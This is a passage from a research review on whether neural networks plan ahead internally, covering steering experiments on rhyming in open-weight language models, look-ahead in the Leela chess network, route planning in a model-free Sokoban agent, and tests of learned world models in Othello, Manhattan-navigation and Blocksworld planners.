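Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by steering 23 models from the same three families. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds and calculated a steering direction for each pair of sounds:

v = 1.5 × (average activation for the target sound − average activation for the original sound)

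Adding *v* at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, but both teams, using different main methods, found the same unusual behaviour in Gemma3 27B.

Even Gemma3 27B can rhyme without using the newline. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the newline, or to the last word of the line instead, but it did much worse when they blocked both. The model may normally get the rhyme from the newline and use the last word only when the newline is unavailable.

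### Two small models and a correction

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning site like Claude's. The prompt was three lines of verse and most of a fourth, ending in "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme, injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn, and measured how likely "around" became. In Gemma, its probability was 46 per cent when the feature was injected at the last token of the prompt and almost zero when it was injected anywhere else.

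But the last token of the prompt comes immediately before the rhyme, so an effect there is as consistent with improvisation as with planning. In July 2026, Jacopin corrected the paper to state that the newline has no causal effect in either model and that the experiment reproduced only the dependence on a single position.

Findings by Nainani and colleagues support the corrected reading. They gave the same "grab it" line that Claude had completed to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which was further trained to follow requests. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their conditions for planning. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final step, where cues about sound and compulsion combined to select the word.

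### Why the studies seem to disagree

Experiments on open-weight models mostly agree about what the models do, although the researchers' conclusions sound incompatible. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and find it in models as small as 1B parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find that even their larger models seldom plan far ahead in verse, and Ma and Rui find an active planning site in one of 14 models.

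| Study | Where the researchers intervened | What had to change | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The rhyme, and how well the line prepares for it | The rhyme often changes in larger models, but the line does not prepare for it better |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Last word and newline | The rhyme | The last word works in most models, the newline in one |
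| Maar and colleagues | Last word and newline | The rhyme, and the words before it | The last word works in all models, the newline clearly in two |
| Jacopin | Each token in turn | The probability of one particular word | Only the token just before the rhyme works |

Much of the difference comes from where the steering is applied. Steering at the last word in an early layer is close to editing the prompt. If you changed "fright" to "fear" in the text, the second line would rhyme with "fear", and nobody would take that as evidence of planning. It would only show that the model uses the first line's ending, as any rhyming system must. An effect from steering at the newline is stronger evidence of planning, because the model must have prepared something there.

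A missing newline effect doesn't rule out planning. A model could look back at "fright" as it writes each word and use the sound to shape the whole line, without storing a plan at the newline. To detect this, researchers have to examine the words in the middle of the line.

Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan rhymes ahead using a method they call regeneration. They took the second line a model had written, removed its last word and the entire first line, and asked the model to finish what was left. If the line had been leading up to a rhyme in "-ight", the model should still tend to choose a word with that sound. All 23 models did this more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that sound about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. In one example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after steering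 towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This is the best evidence for backward planning in small models, and it conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's result more directly than the newline evidence does. But Maar and colleagues asked whether the line alone gives any clue to its rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the line helps a model they were already steering towards that rhyme. A weak clue could easily be missed in the second test. Regeneration also has a weakness, because rhyming words such as "night", "light" and "bright" can share a topic as well as a sound. A line about brightness might therefore suggest "light" without any planning for a rhyme. A shared topic is less likely to explain the result for all ten sounds that Maar and colleagues used.

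Researchers also differ in what they count as the plan. Claude had features for the word "rabbit", whereas most experiments on open models look for a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they could change the chance of getting a particular word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. Smaller models may represent only the sound the line must end in and choose the word later. Jacopin's experiments required a specific word, which is a harder target.

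The evidence is more consistent for question answering. Maar and colleagues steered models between pairs of answers such as "elephant" and "whale", and all 23 models shifted their use of "an" and "a" to suit the new answer. Models write the article before the answer, so the shift can't simply be a consequence of the answer they wrote. This extends Hanna and Ameisen's finding to other model families and smaller models, although it shows only that the frequency of each article changes, not that models do this reliably.

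The researchers also checked that the number in the answer did not simply follow from the verb before it. Asked how many keys remain after four of seven are lost, Gemma3 27B normally answers "are 3". Steering made it write "is" in 93 per cent of attempts at this question and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the represented number as well as the verb. This example was favourable, though. Across the whole test, steering rarely changed the number.

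### Planning while writing code

Researchers can test for planning over longer distances in code than between an article and its noun, and a program either passes its tests or fails. Nainani and colleagues ran their procedure on 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They identified planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36.

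One task was sorting a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The model wrote `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where the 1 means the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma before `key`, eight tokens before the 1. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the sorting rule and failed the test. The comma therefore depended on a feature linked to a token the model had not yet written.

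However, that representation may not be a plan for the character "1". The prompt asks for a sort by the "second value", and the feature could encode that instruction, which later produces both the comma and the 1. The procedure excludes targets that appear word for word in the prompt, but it can't exclude every paraphrase. Even if the feature encodes the instruction, the model uses that instruction well before it writes the number.

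### Computing now for use later

An older question is why a network would learn to prepare for later tokens at all. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one token because it will be useful later, even if it is useless now. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the present token, which also happens to be useful later. A probe could predict later tokens equally well in both cases.

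Training can reward pre-caching because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors at all tokens together. The adjustment follows the gradient, the direction in which the total error changes fastest:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the error at token j, and θᵢ is the network's weights as used at token i. Terms with j = i train the network to reduce the error at the current token, and terms with j > i train it to do work at one token that reduces errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with what they call myopic training, which leaves out the j > i terms. The difference in error, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

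The first experiment used a task that requires a network to prepare for later outputs. The network reads a series of random numbers, and at each step it must output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can calculate each sine when its number arrives and store it, but calculating all ten at once is too hard. Ordinary training produced networks that stored the sines, and in one version of the task their error was 0.003. Myopically trained networks, whose computation at each step was trained only to improve that step's output, had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 they would have scored by always answering zero.

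On ordinary language, however, the early OpenAI model GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, so most of the information about future tokens in its activations was breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in the open model Pythia 2.8B.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning does not separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Representing "accountant" helps a model predict "an", the next token, so even myopic training would reward it. Their a/an result can therefore count as backward planning and still be a case of breadcrumbs. Moving a rhyme to the newline looks more like pre-caching, since the rhyme is usually little help in predicting the next word. This may be one reason why planning is easier to find for an article than for a line.

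Pre-caching also differs from planning, because the network that stores sines has no representation of a target result. It has only learned to do calculations that tend to be useful later.

### How far ahead, and how many continuations

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure planning without choosing a target word in advance. They trained a network to compress blocks of activations into a limited set of codes, then calculated how much the code for one block reveals about the code for another. This quantity is called mutual information:

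I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes, p(a, b) is how often two codes occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose the activations before an answer have two equally common codes, and so do the activations at a later token. If the first code always determines the second, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes match three times in four, the mutual information is 0.19 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is zero.

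The researchers applied this to an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The activations before the output held information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when local syntax was enough. Training models to predict several tokens at once only modestly increased how far ahead this information extended.

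The study also found that models keep information about correct continuations they do not write. This is relevant to whether models compare alternatives, which the rhyme experiments barely address. But the study measures association and does not intervene on the activations, and the paper does not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. A network can hold two routes in its activations without computing where each leads or using the results to choose between them.

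Nainani and colleagues found one case in which a rejected alternative had a causal role. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, before instruction tuning, tried to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Features for two future tokens were active, "2" from the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, and the model wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude, the model may simply have followed the more strongly active candidate. If it had predicted the result of each formula and compared the results, it would have had a reason to reject the minus sign.

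The clearest cases of planning in open-weight models extend from one to about eight tokens ahead. This range partly reflects what researchers chose to test, since a line of verse is short. In general text, Ma and Rui found that their probes became steadily less accurate with distance, and that at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but this result still makes it unlikely that models routinely choose particular words far in advance.

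### What size explains and what the tasks leave out

Planning mostly increases with model size, but size does not explain which models show the newline effect. Gemma2 9B shows it, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Both Gemma models that show the effect do so with and without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create it. Nobody has identified what in Gemma's design or earlier training is responsible.

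The effect of instruction tuning varies by task. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models rhyme better and show stronger signs of planning than base models. In Nainani and colleagues' coding tasks, the base model solved all 11 tasks where the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where the tuned model planned. Yet Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models did slightly better than tuned ones at choosing "an".

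Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning, because the model learns from its own output and has to continue from its own mistakes. Their experiments don't test this, because none isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. The Qwen-3 models had further training after pre-training, but the researchers switched off their written reasoning.

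In all these tasks, the prompt also largely determines the ending. Financial records suggest an accountant, and "fright" needs a rhyme. The model has to find that ending and sometimes prepare for it, but it doesn't have to choose between actions by predicting their results. In the three-block problem, by contrast, lifting B first looks reasonable until you follow the consequences for several moves. An experiment on "an accountant" doesn't test whether a model can follow consequences in this way.

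None of these studies changed how desirable an outcome was while leaving the model's predictions alone. Steering towards "whale" changes which answer the model represents, but not how good that answer would be. The experiments show that several open-weight models look ahead, but they don't show consequentialist planning in any of them.

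## Chess and Sokoban networks that learned to look ahead

The experiments on rhymes and articles gave little evidence that language models compare courses of action. Researchers have found considerably more such evidence in two smaller networks, one that plays chess and one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Neither is a language model, and neither used a search program during the main experiments. Games allow stronger tests than verse because their rules are exact and a move can be clearly right or wrong.

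### How Leela's network picks a move

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) uses a neural network to guide its search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning. Jenner and colleagues studied the part that suggests moves, the policy network, which takes a position and assigns each legal move a probability in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller version has played on the website Lichess without search and reached ratings above 2600, far higher than those of most amateurs.

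The network is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own activations, and attention can copy information between any two squares in either direction. The network scores each move using the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the squares of a future move might also hold information about that move.

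The network contains no search procedure, but it learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela searched before every move. Its training target was to match the moves that the search favoured, so training in effect rewarded it for choosing those moves in one pass.

### Positions that are hard to play by instinct

A strong player can handle many chess positions using general principles, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where those principles fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the third move is the starting player's second.

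They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network assigned a probability above 10 per cent to any of the player's correct moves. They kept only puzzles in which Leela assigned each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless you see the rook move coming. Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set. In 83 per cent of its puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47 per cent before filtering.

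Puzzles selected this way can show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The effects were also generally weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square.

### Patching, attention and a probe

The first line of evidence comes from patching single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. The researchers measured the effect on the correct move in log odds:

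log odds = log [p / (1 − p)]

Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds the network gives the move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect from any of 61 other squares, which excluded the first move's landing square and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

The square that mattered most also changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the altered square, in the middle layers it was h4, and in the late layers it was g6, where the network reads off the score of the knight move.

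Some component must therefore carry information from h4 to g6, and the second line of evidence is that a head labelled L12H12 does this, passing information from a later move to an earlier one. A single number in the head controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers all at once had a much smaller effect.

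Other heads seem to work forward. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached, which requires some knowledge of how moves change the board.

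For the third line of evidence, the researchers trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move. It gives every square y a score

s(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first)) + c

and picks the highest. Here h(y) is the activations at square y, h(first) is the activations where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned. The score is high when the two transformed lists of activations match. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights it managed 15 per cent, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

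These results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the rhyme experiments. The researchers could read the future move from the network, show that the network's current choice depended on that move, and identify part of the mechanism connecting them. But they followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

### Longer lines and rejected moves

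Cruz studied both the length of the lines of play and the alternative lines. In puzzles with solutions of up to seven moves, Cruz found that the probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, but could still recover a little information about the seventh move.

L12H12 carries information from the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third. It responds to a pattern of landing squares, such as a sacrifice, a recapture on the same square and then a move elsewhere, whether the pattern begins now or several moves later. This could be a sign of real planning, since a general method would reuse the same parts at each step, but the network could also be recognising familiar patterns wherever they occur in a line. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

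To study alternatives, Cruz collected 609 positions with two good moves, A and B, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in B's line, the network often became more likely to play A. The probability it gives B therefore depends partly on later moves in B's line. Nobody has shown a similar dependence for "habit" in Claude's couplet.

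Leela could produce this result without an elaborate comparison of the two lines. Its probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely. But giving each option a score that depends on its continuation and then picking the highest is still a comparison, as it was when the Blocksworld planner chose between 94 and 92. It is uncertain whether Leela's scores measure how good each line is or only how strongly it resembles winning lines from training.

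In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for separate lines of play inside a newer Leela network. They approximated its MLPs and attention with interpretable features, then found the hundred features that most affected each of the two leading moves. On average, 7 per cent of the features in the combined set were common to both moves. The network appears to process its candidate moves in parallel, using mostly separate features for each.

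In one position the researchers examined, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 29 per cent and slightly preferred a pawn capture. One of the network's features marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and it was not active on h7. When the researchers copied its activation there, as if the rook could recapture, the probability of the queen move fell to 9 per cent. Changing the move's apparent consequence therefore changed the network's preference. This is only one position, though, and the feature marks which squares the rook defends on the current board, so the network may not have represented the recapture itself.

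### Finding the winning move and playing another

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied into its move-scoring output. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In what the researchers call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the last layers replaced it with another. Using filters like those of the original study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

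The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles, and patching and L12H12 had similar effects in both. However, 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead.

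On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The steered network also failed 129 puzzles it had solved before, so the preference for safety is useful in some positions.

Forgotten puzzles also help show whether the network chooses moves that lead to positions it rates highly. Besides suggesting moves, Leela's network estimates each side's chances of winning. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher. Had it used these estimates to choose between the two moves, it would nearly always have played the winning one.

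The search that generates Leela's training targets put 93 per cent of its weight on the winning move when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles, so a badly chosen training target does not explain the failure. They think the network learned caution from ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where caution is wrong. Researchers who find a plan inside a language model therefore cannot assume that the model will act on it.

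### A Sokoban agent trained only by reward

Leela's network learned from the results of search. The Sokoban agent is a cleaner test of whether planning can arise without search, because its training included no examples of search or finished plans.

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Researchers use the game to test planning because one careless push can make a level impossible many moves before the player would notice. The levels in these experiments have an eight-by-eight playing area, four boxes and four targets.

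Guez, Mirza and colleagues built the agent at DeepMind and described it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory and feeds it back into itself. The memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that others later studied, the network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, and each run is called a tick.

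The training was model-free. In the setup that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used to train their own copy, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step and gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing. If it solves a level in 30 steps without undoing anything, it scores 14 − 3 = 11. After each attempt, training changes the weights in proportion to

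(g − v) × ∇ log π(a)

Here g is the reward that followed an action, v is the reward the network had predicted, and π(a) is the probability the network gave the action. If the network predicted 9 points and the reward was 11, the rule makes the action more likely. The rule doesn't require the network to predict the next board position.

"Model-free" describes only this training method, not how the trained network chooses its actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that in model-based systems, the designers decide where the world model is. If a model-free agent has one, researchers have to find it.

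Guez and colleagues studied only their agent's behaviour. The agent solved 99 per cent of test levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, an agent with an explicit model of its environment. Their agent also learned well from small sets of levels, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. They argued that you would expect these results from a planner. A large collection of learned heuristics might produce some of the same results, so telling the two apart required examining the inside of the network.

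### Watching a plan form

Bush and colleagues hypothesized that the agent's plans consist of two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

The researchers then trained probes to read both from the agent's memory. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, yet it did far better than a probe trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly helped, so the agent mostly stores its plan for a square at that square. When they drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

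Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. They compare this to parallel bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet.

The agent sometimes formed a plan and then dropped it. In one hand-made level, it first planned to take the shortest route, pushing a box down into a corridor towards a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor and stopped the agent from getting behind it. Within a few ticks, the arrows had switched to a longer route that worked. Such examples suggest that the agent checks where a route leads, although the researchers describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

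To find out whether the agent uses these plans, they edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, and changed the memory at chosen squares:

new memory = old memory + w

Here w is the direction that a probe learned for one of the five answers. The researchers added the direction for "never" along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the move that led into it. When they edited the agent's own path in the third layer, it took the long route and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random directions of similar size. When they edited a box's route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The arrows on other squares also changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the agent had replanned rather than just taken one wrong turn.

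In the last test, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of thinking time. Over those ticks, the plan they read from its memory matched its later behavior more and more closely. They also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training, and found that it began to benefit from extra time around when the probes began to detect clear plans.

### Walking in circles

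Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in their copy of the agent on harder, standard levels. Their probe for box movements was more than 90 per cent accurate even 50 steps ahead. Six extra steps of thinking time raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels that the agent needed this extra time to solve, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get the time.

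The researchers also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though each step lowers its score. The plan in its memory improved about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had evidently learned to delay while its plan was unfinished, although its training included no mention of plans.

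The researchers were less sure that the agent searches. They looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none, and they saw no mechanism for choosing between plans held at the same time. They reported with low confidence that the agent does not search, since it might evaluate plans in a way their probe could not detect.

### From the plan to the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's weights and found part of what the earlier work had missed. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number usually means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from these channels, without a probe.

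When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

Small grids of weights, called kernels, build the plan. When a channel for pushing right is active at one square, a kernel activates the same channel one square further right, because that is where the box will be after the push. Other kernels work backward from a target, and a third kind lets a route turn a corner. The agent learned these weights from reward alone, and they encode how an action changes the position of a box, so they are part of a world model in the sense used here.

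Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same kernels spread these numbers back along a route that runs into an obstacle, which weakens the route until another can replace it. When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes part, and the stronger channel stays active. When the researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one route normally soon faded, but both stayed active after the connections between the two channels were removed.

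This is the most complete answer yet to the question about alternatives. The agent represents competing routes, uses its weights to trace where each one leads, and picks one through an identifiable mechanism. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other, separately trained copies of the network.

The evidence on value is more mixed. Positive numbers spread from the targets and negative ones from the obstacles, and the researchers compare these to the Q values in the formal account of planning. But the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer route should have a lower value, and the path channels do not record length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The standard it uses to choose routes therefore agrees with the reward in most levels but is not identical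 to it.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that has itself learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. The agent does pursue a goal, but that goal appears to be fixed in the weights that make targets attractive. Bush and colleagues added or removed walls during play, which tests the agent's knowledge of the world, and the agent found new routes. No experiment did the equivalent of spoiling the rat's food, such as making one target worthless and checking whether the agent stops planning towards it.

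Evidence from other settings is more limited. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network with a different design. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that search for food and avoid predators in a larger simulated world.

### What carries over to language models

These networks show that training can produce internal planning without anyone designing a planner, but not that it has done so in language models. Jenner and colleagues say that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. How far the findings apply depends on several differences between these networks and language models.

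| | Leela's policy network | Sokoban agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | One pass through 15 layers per move | Three layers, run three times per step, with a memory | One pass through a fixed number of layers per token |
| Input | The whole board | The whole board | The text so far |
| Training | Match the results of search | Earn rewards | Predict text, often followed by training on rewards |
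| Where a future step is likely to show up | The squares of the move | The squares on the route | Not known in advance |

The Sokoban agent can keep improving a plan while it waits, because it feeds its memory back through the same layers. A language model can't do this within a single forward pass. Its computation for later tokens can use earlier results, but the output of its last layers can return to its first layers only through the token it writes. A long unwritten plan therefore has to fit within a limited number of layers. Leela fits several moves of look-ahead into 15 layers, and the weak results for the seventh move suggest that it can't look much further ahead.

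Writing removes this limit, because a model that reasons in text before answering gets another pass for every token, much as the Sokoban agent gets more ticks by walking in circles. The agent is therefore a better comparison for written-out planning than for latent planning, although people can read the model's text, whereas they had to decode the agent's memory. Recurrence isn't necessary for playing Sokoban well, since a conventional network without it solved 96 per cent of the test levels that Guez and colleagues used.

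The difference between the environments is probably more important. In Sokoban an action affects only nearby squares, and always in the same way, so a small kernel can capture most of what happens. The effects of a language agent's actions follow no such rule. If an agent asks a colleague for a file, the result depends on facts that may not be in its input. A language model would need a much broader world model to plan over such actions, and a network's success at chess or Sokoban is little evidence that a language model has one.

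Boards also make planned moves easier for researchers to find. The square h4 exists before the rook gets there, so Jenner and colleagues could guess where to look for the future move. A word that a model has not written yet has no position in the text, which is one reason the search for where models plan rhymes gave uneven results.

Even so, researchers can use some of the same methods on language models that act in simple worlds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a probe for decoding an agent's whole route through a grid from its activations, before and after the agent reasons in text. The probe predicts every step at once, so it cannot use its prediction of the first step to work out the second. This reduces the risk that the probe does the planning itself. To show that the agent uses the route, researchers would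 still have to edit the route in the activations and see whether the agent goes another way, as Bush and colleagues did.

The chess and Sokoban networks were trained differently from each other and from language models. The Sokoban agent was rewarded for getting boxes onto targets, so training favored any internal process that helped it foresee a jammed box. A model trained to predict text is rewarded for writing what people would write, regardless of what happens after someone reads it. Imitation can still produce look-ahead if the imitated behavior depends on it. Leela's policy network also learned by imitation, but it imitated a search program's choices, which are very hard to predict without looking ahead. Most sentences that people write are much easier to continue, so ordinary text gives a network weaker and less regular pressure to plan.

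Many current language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems or finishing tasks. This makes their training more like the Sokoban agent's, and it makes internal planning more plausible in them than in models that only imitate text. But the rewards can equally strengthen planning in the text a model writes, which can extend over many forward passes.

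## Whether models trained on plans learn how their world works

The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone how a push moves a box. Language models learn mostly from text, which includes many plans written by people and programs. A model trained on such plans might learn what each action does, or only which action tends to come next. In the three-block problem, it could write "unstack C from A" because plans for such piles usually start that way, without representing that this leaves A clear.

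Some researchers use "world model" for a representation of the current state alone, such as where the blocks are. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for models that predict the next state.

### An Othello board and a map of Manhattan

Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The network received only lists of moves, but the researchers could use probes to read the positions of the discs from its activations. When they edited those positions in the activations, the predicted moves changed as if the board had changed, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

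In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can pass similar tests without having learned a coherent model of the world. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets. Both almost always proposed a legal turn, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97 per cent of new trips.

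Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map of its world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

Their harder test takes the network to the same intersection by two different routes, with the same destination ahead. The legal ways to continue are the same either way, but the network trained on shortest routes allowed the same continuations after both routes in only 10 per cent of cases, and the one trained on random walks in 50 per cent. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's directions had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan does not have. When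 the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so scattered errors can't explain the distortions.

The incoherent map led to invalid trips when the researchers forced detours. When 1 per cent of turns were random detours, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and at 10 per cent of turns it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still completed 97 per cent of its trips when half the turns were detours. Its training had covered far more of the situations that a detour can lead to.

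Othello showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained one network on artificial games and another on championship games, and both did well on the ordinary tests. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, and that it failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it. The network trained on artificial games did well on both of these tests.

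Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models with puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this shows only that a model can succeed at a task while having an inconsistent picture of it.

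Later work on the Othello network has produced mixed results. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites evidence that the board representation has a causal role, but also a finding that the network's world model is fragmented. A network may track part of the board by a general rule and the rest by patterns that work only in some positions.

### Fine-tuning a language model on plans

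*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) examines a pre-trained language model rather than a small network built for one game. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on plans for Blocksworld and for Logistics, a simplified delivery problem in which an airplane carries packages between cities. Each example gave the goal, the starting state and a list of legal actions, but not the states in between, so the model could learn an action's effects only from what came before and after it.

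The researchers compared three kinds of training data. A conventional planning program produced the "optimal" plans. Random walks consisted of two to five random legal actions, with the final state used as the goal. Enhanced random walks never revisited a state, so they reached more distinct states. The researchers used the same number of plans of each kind, and the resulting models solved 97 to 100 per cent of new problems of the size they had trained on.

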